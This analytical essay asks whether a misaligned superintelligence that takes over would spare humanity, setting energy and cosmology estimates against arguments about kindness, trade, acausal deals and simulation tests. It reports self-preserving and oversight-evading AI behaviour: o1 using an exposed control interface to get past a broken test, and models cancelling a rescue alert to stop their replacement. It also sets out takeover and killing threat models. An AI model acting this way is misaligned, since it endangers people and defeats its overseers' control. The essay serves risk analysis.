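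The analogy shows that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to spare it. An indifferent AI would gain a little by taking the last of the sunlight and would lose nothing it cares about. The argument that space is big, so the AI will leave us alone, therefore works only if the AI has some reason to want people alive. Yudkowsky points out that if it had such a reason, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth alone.

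The analogy assumes that the AI doesn't care about people and has nothing to gain from trade, so it doesn't prove that the AI has no reason to spare Earth. If the AI cares even slightly, it does matter how little it would give up, since people readily spend $77 on something they only mildly like.

A gap would have to let out more light than the Earth receives, because the Sun is not a point. For the whole Sun to be visible from Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a hole about 430,000 km in radius, and most of the light that came through would miss us. The hole would let out about 14 millionths of the Sun's output, which is $2.3 million on Arnault's scale, although the AI could put more collectors farther out to catch the stray light. The collectors at Mercury's distance would also circle the Sun every 88 days, so the AI would have to turn each one edge-on whenever it passed between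 us and the Sun. The lost light and extra work would be small for an AI that owns a swarm, but it couldn't spare the Earth just by ignoring it, because our daylight would depend on that work continuing.

### Might it want less than everything?

An AI with modest needs would not build the swarm, because it might run on a few power stations and have no use for the rest of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the Sun's light, and he gives several reasons to expect this.

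The simplest reason to doubt that an AI would be content with little is commercial. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Marginal Revolution quotes Smith's proposal to let a fairly smart AI edit its own goals, so that it could turn itself into a "harmless stoner" instead of chasing satisfaction in the outside world. Even if that worked, a more profitable AI would soon replace it. Yudkowsky adds that we can't infer much from easygoing people, because nobody has ever offered them the universe.

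Yudkowsky's main evidence from real systems is an example of persistence. In 2024 OpenAI tested o1, then its newest model, on a security exercise that required breaking into a computer and reading a hidden piece of text. Because of a fault in the test, the target computer never started. The model searched the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a fresh copy of the target with an instruction to print the hidden text. Yudkowsky attributes this to OpenAI's training, which reinforced chains of reasoning that reached correct answers. That training taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another way, and he thinks the same habits led it to work around the broken software. He expects companies to keep strengthening these habits because an AI that gives up easily can't solve hard problems.

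That test is now two years old, and the stakes were low. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, OpenAI reported that its test infrastructure stayed secure because its security didn't depend on the barriers around the test computers. Still, the episode is some evidence that a limited task doesn't limit what an AI does to complete it. The model only had to read one piece of text, and it took control of part of the test system to do so.

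The o1 example is much less informative about whether an AI would keep taking resources once it had what it wanted. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that o1 looked for more after it had read the text. Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, contests every pawn but doesn't try to acquire a second board. An AI could be very persistent in pursuing a goal and still have little appetite for more resources after reaching it.

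Yudkowsky gives two theoretical arguments that an AI would want ever more resources. First, a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a tireless servant, which may not share its limits. Second, training could give an AI a hundred different wants, and if even one of them can always be satisfied slightly better with more energy, the AI will want the whole Sun. The second argument is quite strong if that want never fades. It is weaker if the AI gains less and less from each addition, because a faint wish for more sunlight could then lose to an equally faint wish to leave the Earth alone. We don't know which kind of wants training would produce in a superintelligence.

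Having many AIs makes moderation less reliable. If nine superintelligences were content with a few power stations and the tenth wanted a Dyson swarm, people would lose their sunlight unless the nine were willing and able to stop the tenth.

Even a firm limit on how much an AI wants protects people only if the limit is low enough. An AI that wanted ten times the energy humanity uses now could get it from solar panels covering roughly half the area of the Sahara, and most people could stay where they are. If it wanted two hundred times humanity's current use, still a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, it could get all of that by covering about three-quarters of the world's land, and it might never have a reason to go to Mercury.

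## What would it cost the AI to keep people alive?

An AI that keeps people alive gives up the resources they use and any construction that would kill them. For an AI that can travel between the stars, the resources people use are trivial. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that the part of the universe we could still affect contains at least a billion trillion stars. The AI would give up only one of those stars if it left us the Sun and all its planets for ever.

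The AI would lose more by building slowly at first to keep the Earth habitable, because its probes would set out later and reach every other star and galaxy later. Christiano and Greenblatt both think this delay would be the AI's main loss from sparing people.

### How growth would overheat the Earth

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, including the part that does useful work. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, studied how this heat would affect a planet whose inhabitants keep using more energy. Our own waste heat now averages only about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases we have added trap about 2.7. But waste heat grows in proportion to energy use, and nuclear power stations produce it too, even though they emit no carbon.

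We can calculate how many times energy use would have to double before waste heat matched the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The world's energy supply was slightly over 600 exajoules in 2025, or about 19 trillion watts, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*. The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Sunlight arrives at 1,360 watts per square metre, but because the Earth is a sphere, the average over its surface is a quarter of that. The planet absorbs about 70% of this sunlight.

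Sunlight absorbed: 1,360 ÷ 4 × 0.7 = 238 watts per square metre

Waste heat now: 19 × 10¹² ÷ (5.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.037 watts per square metre

Ratio: 238 ÷ 0.037 ≈ 6,400 ≈ 2^12.6

Thirteen doublings would therefore be more than enough. At the 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, they would take over 500 years. An AI that doubled its energy use every year would need less than 13 years, and one that doubled it every week would need three months.

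The Earth would become unlivable before the last doubling. In Balbi and Lingam's model, waste heat equal to a fraction q of absorbed sunlight raises the average surface temperature from 288 kelvin (about 15°C) to 288 × (1 + q)^¼ kelvin. The table applies this formula to the danger levels they discuss.

| Warming | What happens | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|---|
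| 6°C | Possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 9% | 9.1 |
| 12°C | Heat makes large areas uninhabitable for humans and many other mammals | 18% | 10.1 |
| 42°C | The Earth begins to lose its water to space | 72% | 12.2 |
| 54°C | Waste heat equals sunlight | 100% | 12.6 |

Balbi and Lingam think their formula underestimates the warming because it leaves out atmospheric changes that would trap more heat. Even so, the first and third lines are only about three doublings apart.

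Greenblatt mentions boiling the oceans as one way that industrial expansion could kill everyone. With as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, it would take about a thousand years to heat and evaporate all that water, and harvests would fail long before then. But the sea warms slowly, so an AI that doubled every week could pass every level in the table before the oceans were much hotter, though the land would heat up sooner.

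Solar panels on the ground add less heat. As Balbi and Lingam explain, they only add the heat from light that the ground would otherwise have reflected. By the same formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27°C. To get much more power than that, the AI would need nuclear fuel or power sent down from space, and all of that energy would add heat to the planet.

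### What a delay would cost

Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He estimated that by killing everyone, it could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that it would reduce the AIs' eventual resources by well under a billionth.

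Ord's figures allow us to check this. Space is expanding faster and faster, so distant galaxies are moving out of reach, and beyond a certain distance nothing we send can ever catch up with them, not even light. That limit is now 16.5 billion light years away, and it comes closer by about one light year every year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of space lost each year is about three times the share of the radius lost:

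3 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

By waiting a year, the AI would lose one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to about one in five billion, a figure he had already given in *The Precipice* (2020). A month's delay would lose it one part in 66 billion. It would lose a trillionth by waiting two days and a billionth by waiting five and a half years, so Christiano's range covers any delay between those two. Greenblatt's ceiling holds comfortably for a month's delay and fairly well for a year's.

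Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still reachable and that about three move out of reach each year. Delaying expansion into space by a month therefore loses about a quarter of a galaxy, which is an enormous loss in absolute terms because it contains more than ten billion stars. Leaving people the Solar System means giving up only one star, so the delay matters far more than what people consume.

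The estimate depends little on how fast the AI's probes travel. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter, but a year's delay would still put about the same share of it out of reach. Ord finds that this holds down to about 2% of the speed of light. Below about 0.2%, the probes might never leave our galaxy, in which case it wouldn't matter to the AI that other galaxies were moving away.

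The calculation also assumes that the AI values distant galaxies as much as near ones. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that this depends on the AI's goals. If its goals require all its parts to stay in contact, it has little to gain beyond the largest cluster of galaxies it can settle, because the expansion of space will cut off everything else. Losing galaxies at the edge would then matter little to it. It would still lose starlight while it waited, but the Sun should burn steadily for about another five billion years, so a year's delay would waste only about one part in five billion of the Sun's remaining light.

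If an AI stayed in the Solar System, its main loss would instead be the daylight it left us. Even if it caught the light passing around the Earth, it would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, over twenty times what a month's delay would waste.

Cosmology is another source of uncertainty. Ord uses the standard model, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, never changes. If the expansion eventually tore all matter apart, as it does in some other models, the AI would have less time and could lose more from a delay. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on the galaxies the AI could reach, and it would probably lose less from a delay.

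### Is a month realistic?

The length of the delay depends on how fast the AI's industry grows and how much it must do differently to protect people, so nobody can calculate it from a cosmological formula. As a simple example, suppose the AI limits its warming of the Earth to 2°C. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, it can then use about 180 times as much energy on Earth as humanity does now, which takes seven and a half doublings. A careless AI could double its energy use on Earth five more times before its waste heat equalled the sunlight. The careful AI has to do those five doublings in space. If each takes twice as long there, it will fall behind by five times the period its industry needs to double on Earth.

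*When will AI transform the physical world*, by Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought, discusses the argument that this period could fall to a week. In the growth they describe, AIs first direct human workers, then machines build more machines without people, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Robot production today grows much more slowly. The last three rows of the table use doubling times for 2022 to 2025 from Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*.

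| If industry doubles as fast as | Doubling time | Delay | Share of reachable space lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case Davidson and MacAskill discuss | 1 week | 5 weeks | 1 part in 57 billion |
| Production of humanoid robots | 6 months | 2.5 years | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Production of drones | 33 months | 14 years | 1 part in 400 million |
| Production of robotic arms | 98 months | 41 years | 1 part in 135 million |

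A delay of about a month therefore fits an industry that doubles every week. The record so far doesn't show that such fast growth is possible. Even the figure for humanoid robots is weak evidence for it, because factories made only about 16,000 of them in 2025 and, as Epoch AI notes, most buyers don't yet want them for productive work. However, human companies have to find customers for their robots, while an AI that had taken over could put every robot to work making more robots.

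Growth might also speed up over time. According to *The industrial explosion*, another Forethought analysis, the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubled every time the number of robots did, thirteen doublings would take about two years, and the careful AI in the example would lose only a few days. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, thirteen would take about eight years, and the careful AI would lose nearly two years.

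A reader of that analysis objected that it may underestimate the shortest possible doubling time for solar-powered factories, because building them takes a lot of energy. This is a serious problem on Earth, where today's solar panels need roughly a year in a sunny place to generate the energy that went into making them. Even if all their output went into making more panels, and nothing else limited production, their number would double only about every eight months. For the number to double every week, a panel would have to generate that energy in ten days.

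But the same objection also means that sparing people would slow the AI less. In space near Mercury, a solar panel gets about fifty times as much light as an average panel on the ground, so today's panels could generate the energy used to make them in about a week. If energy is what limits growth, an AI might grow faster there than on Earth, and keeping its factories away from us would delay it very little once it had established itself. The assumption that each doubling takes twice as long in space would then be too pessimistic.

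So the delay could easily be ten times longer than a month, or several hundred times longer if industry is slow. The claim that the AI would lose very little is much safer than the estimate of a month, because even a 41-year delay would lose it less than a hundred-millionth of the resources it could otherwise get. Christiano also pointed out that the views common at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he finds implausible, would suggest a delay of hours or days. If Soares is right that an AI would become powerful very quickly, it would have even less to gain by killing us to save time.

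### Three kinds of survival

These figures are for keeping the Earth habitable, which Greenblatt thinks would take more resources than other ways of keeping people alive. He still expects it to take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people's bodies alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth or less.

He doesn't estimate the resources needed for shelters separately, but a rough estimate is easy. If each of 8.2 billion people needed 50 tonnes of building, the shelters would weigh about 410 billion tonnes. Humanity now adds about 30 billion tonnes of objects to the world each year, so an industry a hundred times as large could produce the shelters in seven weeks. Growing food under lamps might take 10 kilowatts per person. For everyone, that comes to about four times humanity's present energy use, or 4% of the energy available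 to an industry a hundred times as large.

The same industry could build shelters for ten thousand people, enough to avoid extinction, with about five seconds of its output. An AI that cared slightly about whether humanity survived, but not about each person, could therefore let nearly everyone die and keep almost all the resources needed to save everyone.

Uploads may take even fewer resources because they don't need farms, air or a planet. They might need a trillionth of the resources within the AI's reach, which by Ord's figures is what it would lose by delaying its expansion for two days. Nobody knows how to scan a living brain and run a working copy, so this estimate is much more speculative than the other two. Keeping only uploads would also preserve much less. An AI that kept people in shelters could overheat the oceans and destroy every forest, city and wild animal outside, but one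 that kept only uploads could take the whole Earth apart.

An AI might keep people alive by uploading their minds instead of preserving Earth, though someone who hears that it could spare humanity with a billionth of its resources will probably imagine staying on Earth. If the AI were willing to use only a hundredth of that amount, it might choose uploads because preserving Earth would take more.

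### When the cost is no longer small

A small share of an enormous total can still be a lot. One reader of Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains a thousand for each star it uses. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion units, far more than it would gain from the Solar System but far less than it would gain from the reachable universe. The reader thought such an AI would slow its expansion to spare us.

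On those numbers, the AI would accept a delay of only about half an hour to keep people alive. It values humanity at eight million stars, and it loses nearly five thousand stars for every second it waits, even at the low end of Ord's star count. The comparison with a billionth of its resources is therefore useful only if the AI's concern for people grows with its wealth, or is already very large compared with its interest in a single star.

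By waiting, the AI could also lose much more than the galaxies that move out of its reach. Greenblatt says slight concern for people might not be enough if the AI is in effect impatient, so that a month's delay reduces the value of its plans by much more than one part in a million. Even mild impatience could do this. An AI that valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, an ordinary rate for a human investor, would lose about 0.4% of the value of its plans in a month, some 270 million times what it would lose in galaxies. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely, because the AI would have less to gain from a distant future and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

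A patient AI could still be in a hurry if it was in danger. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance that an attack by another AI, a human revolt, or something else would ruin its plans during the extra month. Its expected loss from that risk would be about 66,000 times its loss from the lost galaxies. The AI would lose as little from the delay as Christiano and Greenblatt think only if it were extremely secure while it waited.

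An AI with rivals would lose even more by protecting people. If two AIs of equal size both double their industry every week, and one delays its growth by a month to protect people, the other will end up about twenty times as large. The first will then have about 5% of their combined industry instead of half. Even a three-day delay would reduce its share to about 43%. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a similar race between human states, in which the leading country might outgrow the rest of the world combined.

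If both AIs slowed down equally, each would keep its half, and together they would lose only one part in 66 billion. But each would have to trust the other or be able to check that it wasn't cheating. Greenblatt therefore limits this exception to cases where the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial part of its share by protecting people. An AI in such a race might still keep a few thousand people in a shelter, since that takes seconds of its industry's output instead of a month.

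Greenblatt's last exception is neglect. People and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities, even when doing so would take few resources, because someone still has to plan and supervise the work. An AI might likewise care very slightly about human survival and never act on it. He considers this plausible but unlikely, partly because an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion might be better than we are at minor tasks. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail because of any of these exceptions at around 20%.

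Christiano warns that an AI might want the Earth in particular, for example to turn it into a giant data centre. The billions of other galaxies would then be no substitute for the land people live on. Farms and pastures cover roughly a third of the world's land, so leaving them alone would mean giving up about a third of the site. If the AI covered all the land with 20% efficient solar panels and kept everyone in shelters, feeding them would take about 1.5% of its electricity. That is millions of times more than a billionth, but feeding ten thousand people would take only one part in 55 million.

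## Would the AI have any reason to pay that cost?

Soares and Greenblatt agree that an indifferent AI with all the power would not give up even a billionth of its resources to keep people alive. Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, thinks the main question is therefore whether the AI would have even a tiny preference for or against people.

An AI might itself prefer that people survive, people might have something to offer it in exchange, or someone else might give it something for keeping them alive. The two sets of estimates below are not based on data. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that there is an 85% chance of at least a small motive from these sources, and perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on human survival. One reader agreed with the outline of his argument but put the chance at no more than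 10 to 15%, giving 1% to the AI's own preferences, 1% to bargains with humans in other worlds, and 5 to 10% to dealings with aliens.

### A little kindness left over from training

Christiano starts from human behavior. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and says most societies would happily spend more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. A billionth would be about $100,000 a year, which a large zoo spends in a few days. He suspects that most minds have messy preferences, and he can't name an intelligent system that would reliably not care at all.

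He developed the argument in comments on another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He says humans care slightly about what cows want, not just about having cows around, even though cows have no power over them. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have been able to study, and they have this trait. A mind with many separate preferences has many chances to include one like it, and training would hardly ever remove a preference that affects only a trillionth of what the AI does.

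Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from many accidents of our history. In Christiano's summary of his view, our ancestors lived by trading favours, had neighbours who were usually allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Aliens would probably have had a different history, and a machine has no such history at all, so Yudkowsky gives the machine practically no chance of turning out kind. Christiano argues that if ten unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, then kindness is easy to produce, and an AI would probably have some causes of its own. It learns by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and its makers reward it for treating users well. He concedes that evolution mostly shaped us before we were clever, whereas developers go on training an AI as it gets smarter. If that training often rewarded ruthlessness, it could eventually remove the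 kindness.

Soares's main objection is that getting an AI to care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and thinks its values over, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A preference can keep people safe while an AI is weak and stop doing so once it is strong. Suppose training leaves an AI with a preference for conversations in which the other party sounds delighted. While it is weak, it can get them only by pleasing people. Once it can build anything it likes, it could make billions of simulations that sound delighted, and real people would be a less efficient way to satisfy the preference. Greenblatt's sceptical reader expects almost the same outcome. Soares compares it to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

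Some human concern for animals is of this kind. One participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* likes chickens, loathes factory farming, and would spend a large part of their own resources to end it, but would not mind at all if the future contained no chickens.

Christiano answers that caring about existing creatures is different from wanting a certain kind of creature to exist. Someone trying to help a weaker species will normally try something else if the species dreads the proposed help. A commenter on Soares's earlier post describes a similar motive, respect for the boundaries of anyone who already exists. An AI with that motive would not want to create humans, but it would leave us alone because we already exist, and it would not accept an improved copy of humanity as a substitute. By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned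 AI to keep existing people and warp them to suit its preferences.

Christiano argues persuasively that nobody has good reason to be nearly certain an AI would care nothing at all. The chance that it would care about the people now alive and what they want is smaller, because only some of the small concerns it might have are of that kind.

### Does slight care earn a slight share?

Even the right kind of concern might never affect what the AI does. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. If the two cost the same, the shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the money on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, and still let them die to get a galaxy it likes better.

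A comment under *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* argues that an AI might kill people or let them die even if Christiano is right that it would inherit some of every human value. The commenter asks how many of your children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat, or just stop feeding it. An AI that could turn all matter into descendants it loved as much as you love your children would face the same choice about the matter people need to survive.

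The argument works if each extra galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the one before. It can fail if the AI has diminishing returns, meaning that it gains less and less from each addition. Suppose the AI can reach 20 billion galaxies and values human survival at a thousandth of what it would gain from its first galaxy. Sparing people delays it by a month, which loses it about a quarter of a galaxy. If every galaxy is worth the same, this loss is 250 times what people are worth to the AI, and it lets them die. Now suppose instead that the value of its galaxies grows only with the logarithm of their number, so that each doubling adds about the same amount:

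Value of n galaxies: ln(1 + n)

Value of human survival: ln 2 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁴

Value of the lost quarter of a galaxy: 0.25 ÷ (2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹

Human survival is now worth about 55 million times the loss, so the AI waits. Most people resemble this second AI, because an extra thousand dollars would buy a rich person little they still want. A paperclip maximiser resembles the first, because it values every paperclip equally.

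Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on diminishing returns. He told the commenter that by "slight care" he means a willingness to pay small costs in the decisions the AI actually faces, and that the shopper has only a slight preference for having apples too. He says even people who judge actions mostly by their results probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't have this reluctance. The commenter thought Greenblatt's kind of caring fits some humans well but fits a typical AI trained by reward poorly.

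### Could people pay their own way?

An AI that cares nothing for people might still keep them alive if it got more by trading with them than by taking what they have. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky works through an example in which each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

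| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both, especially buns. So it bakes 60 buns and makes only 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. They swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country then has the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

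The law of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, but an AI would also consider conquest. Trading with Sylvania saves Freedonia one hour. If Sylvania's land would save it two, Freedonia does better by driving the Sylvanians off and using the land itself. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic also assumes everyone's labour continues to exist, but workers have to eat. Horses still went to the glue factory once there were cars, because their work didn't always cover the cost of their hay. Comparative advantage didn't protect Native Americans either, because their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

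To an AI with good solar panels, feeding people would seem a poor use of land. The world has roughly 0.19 hectares of cropland per person. Panels that converted a fifth of the sunlight on that area would supply about 70 kilowatts, or nearly 1,700 kilowatt-hours a day. A fit labourer does about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of physical work in a day. Mental work is harder to compare, but the same panels could run dozens of today's most powerful AI chips, and a person would have to be more useful to the AI than all of them to justify the land.

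An AI has a much stronger reason to trade while power is still divided. War is destructive and risky even for the winner, so an AI that is stronger than any one rival but weaker than all of them together may do better by obeying the law and getting rich. AIs would also want their property to be safe from one another. If they agreed to seize everything humans own, each would have some reason to fear that it was next, much as people of 70 would be alarmed if a state confiscated the wealth of everyone over 80. On this view, people could live off pensions and investments long after their labour had lost its value.

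One weakness of that comparison is that people of 70 expect to turn 80, while an AI will never become human. AIs could therefore make an exception of us without much danger to themselves. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant expected even competing AIs to cooperate in disempowering humans, citing the colonial powers, which constantly fought each other while conquering other peoples. Another doubted that AIs could coordinate more easily with one another than with us.

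After a takeover, an earlier deal helps people only if the AI keeps a promise that nobody can enforce. Soares imagines a paperclip maximiser locked in a box, whose owner will release it in exchange for half the universe. The owner guesses there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise, and lets it out. Because the owner was only guessing, the AI would have got out whether or not it meant to keep its promise, and it gets twice as many paperclips by breaking it. It would have a reason to hand over half the universe only if the owner understood its mind well enough to release it if, and only if, it was going to do so. Soares thinks anyone who could do that could probably build an aligned AI instead.

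### Could somebody else pay?

Greenblatt told a reader that maybe 60% of his hope came from outside buyers and 40% from the AI's own kindness. The easiest buyers to imagine are aliens. An AI that spreads through space might one day meet another civilisation, and some of the aliens might offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt thinks it could be enough for a tiny fraction of them to care. The reader, who was sceptical, thought they would have to be sad about losing humans in particular, so that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for it.

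The AI would also have to choose between keeping people alive and storing scans of their brains. It might wait millions of years for a buyer, and scans are easier to carry than people. If the buyer would accept scans, the prospect of a sale gives the AI no reason to keep anyone alive. Greenblatt replies that keeping people alive would not delay the AI much more than scanning them, because most of the delay comes from rounding everyone up before they die, which the AI has to do for scans too.

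In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) adds that aliens might trust an AI less if they learned it had exterminated its makers, and that they could already know of us from radio signals that left Earth decades ago. The letter, which revises a 2023 one by other writers, also argues from self-interest that an AI that keeps people alive can still change its mind later, and that an AI would benefit from a norm that created beings don't kill their creators, because it can't closely control agents it sends to distant stars. However, the scans would preserve much of the option to change its mind, and an AI that could build reliably loyal agents would not need the norm. Chakrabarti hopes the letter will end up in training data but admits that the effort is probably quixotic.

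Acausal trade is stranger, because the two sides never meet or exchange a message. Each predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history went differently in other branches of reality, and in some of them humans may have built AI safely. Those humans could decide to make some paperclips in their own branch for each paperclip maximiser in another branch that spares its humans. A maximiser that predicted this, and valued paperclips in every branch, would get more of them by sparing us, although it would never see the ones those humans made.

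Whether the successful branches have enough resources for this depends on how common they are. Suppose they must give up a billionth of a universe for each failed branch. If one branch in a hundred succeeds, it must cover 99 failed ones, which takes about a ten-millionth of its resources. If one in a million succeeds, it must give up a thousandth, and if one in a billion succeeds, it must give up everything. Greenblatt's sceptical reader thinks the successful branches would be too rare to have much to bargain with.

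Soares thinks kind beings would spend their resources elsewhere anyway, because they could create more good lives in their own worlds than by bribing a hostile AI in ours. They could also use those resources for countless other things, and he asks why they would choose to help us instead. Humans in nearby branches would have an obvious reason to help, since many of them would have been the same people as us before the branches split. Christiano says that humans would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

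Another version, evidential cooperation in large worlds, doesn't require a bargain. An AI treats its own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere are choosing. If it protects things that others value, similar minds are probably protecting things that it values. Christiano thinks this is enough to make an AI care very slightly about whatever matters a lot to evolved civilisations. Soares said it had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. Greenblatt grants that these mechanisms help only if the AI cares about at least some of them, which isn't obvious.

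An AI might also spare people because it suspects that someone is testing it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces this idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later called it anthropic capture. In Matolcsi's version, humans who have safely built AI simulate many societies that are about to build it, and they reward the simulated AIs that take over but spare people. An AI that has just taken over the real world can't be sure it isn't in one of these simulations. This can give it a reason to spare people even if it thinks a simulation is unlikely. If sparing people means giving up a billionth of a universe, and the AI sees one chance in a million that it is in a test, it breaks even with a reward of a thousandth of a universe.

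*Distinguishing test from training* objects that it is hard to make a superintelligence unsure of something you find obvious yourself. Soares asks readers to imagine that slow, rather stupid aliens are putting a copy of the reader's mind through nested simulations, and to consider how that copy would know when it had finally reached the outside. His answer is that reality contains far more computing power than any simulation within it, so a superintelligence could tell by building enormous computers and solving problems that no simulated machine could.

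Matolcsi has in mind an AI just clever enough to take over, which hasn't had time to build enormous computers. That seems a fair reply, but it may only show that the AI would delay killing people. The AI could keep them alive while it was unsure whether it was in a simulation, build the computers, and kill everyone once it knew it wasn't. To prevent this, the simulators would have to reward only AIs that had bound themselves to spare people permanently.

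### What current models seem to value

Researchers can at least look for kindness in existing AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and calculated from the answers how much each model valued each outcome. Larger models answered more consistently. They valued human lives, but unequally. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These preferences are disturbing, but an AI that acted on them would not be indifferent to people, and it would devote far more than a trillionth of its resources to saving them.

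Models don't always act as kindly as their answers suggest. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models were willing to cancel it. Anthropic stressed that the scenario was very contrived, but these models still put their other aims ahead of a human life, as the peaches argument predicts.

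The models in both studies are more than a year old, and there are deeper reasons the results may not carry over to a superintelligence. A language model can imitate almost anyone, from Buddha to Stalin, as the commenter with the dog example puts it, so its answers may describe a character it is playing. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes agrees that language models have some kindness but gives even odds that a more capable AI, once it reasons about its goals, would in effect maximise whichever one was strongest. Even if most AIs turn out kind, the few that don't are more likely to seize power, so a takeover would itself be evidence that the AI behind it was not kind.

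### Wishes that would do people harm

If slight preferences decide whether people live, then slight preferences for harming them matter just as much. A participant in the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* asked why an AI with a trillionth of concern for weak creatures couldn't also have an equally slight wish to watch its enemies suffer or to exercise arbitrary power over others, and thought it might be better if such an AI simply killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about humans in ways that conflict with what we want, and disputed only the claim that it would be indifferent to us.

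Training can produce hostility that nobody intended, at least in what a model writes. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes answered unrelated questions by saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The experiment doesn't show whether the model wanted anything it described, or would still want it after becoming much more capable.

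Greenblatt doubts that a wish to harm people would usually last. An AI that thought its values over would probably end up caring about something less specific than what happens to the humans now alive. But someone else could offer it something in return for hurting people, as part of a threat against beings who care about us, and he expects this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death.

An AI could also kill people because of a small wish that sounds harmless. The commenter with the peaches lists wishes to cure cancer, grow the economy, make the Earth beautiful or maximise obedience to the law. Any of these could lead an AI to remove humans from the planet, since a world without people has no human cancer or crime. Greenblatt replies that an AI could keep people alive with fairly few resources while it did something else with the Earth, so it could act on a small wish to remake the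 planet and still satisfy a small wish to preserve its inhabitants. This reply doesn't work if the AI wants to remake the people themselves. If it wanted to dominate or torment them, it would even have a reason to keep some of them alive, so extinction would be less likely, but the survivors would be much worse off.

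## Would it kill people because they are a threat?

An AI might kill people to stop them from trying to take back the power they had lost to it. This is Soares's second argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He grants that people alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but people who have just built one could build another, which might be a serious problem for the first. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to secure everything it owns against whatever they built next.

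This argument doesn't depend on the AI wanting farmland or sunlight, so it would apply even to an AI that did all its building on Mercury. Soares adds in a footnote that the AI would take people apart early, even before it could turn their atoms into anything more useful, to stop them from creating other AIs.

### Guards for everyone

The AI could watch people instead of killing them. Soares doubts that this would be easier, because people would be "clever antagonists" who kept trying to get around the surveillance.

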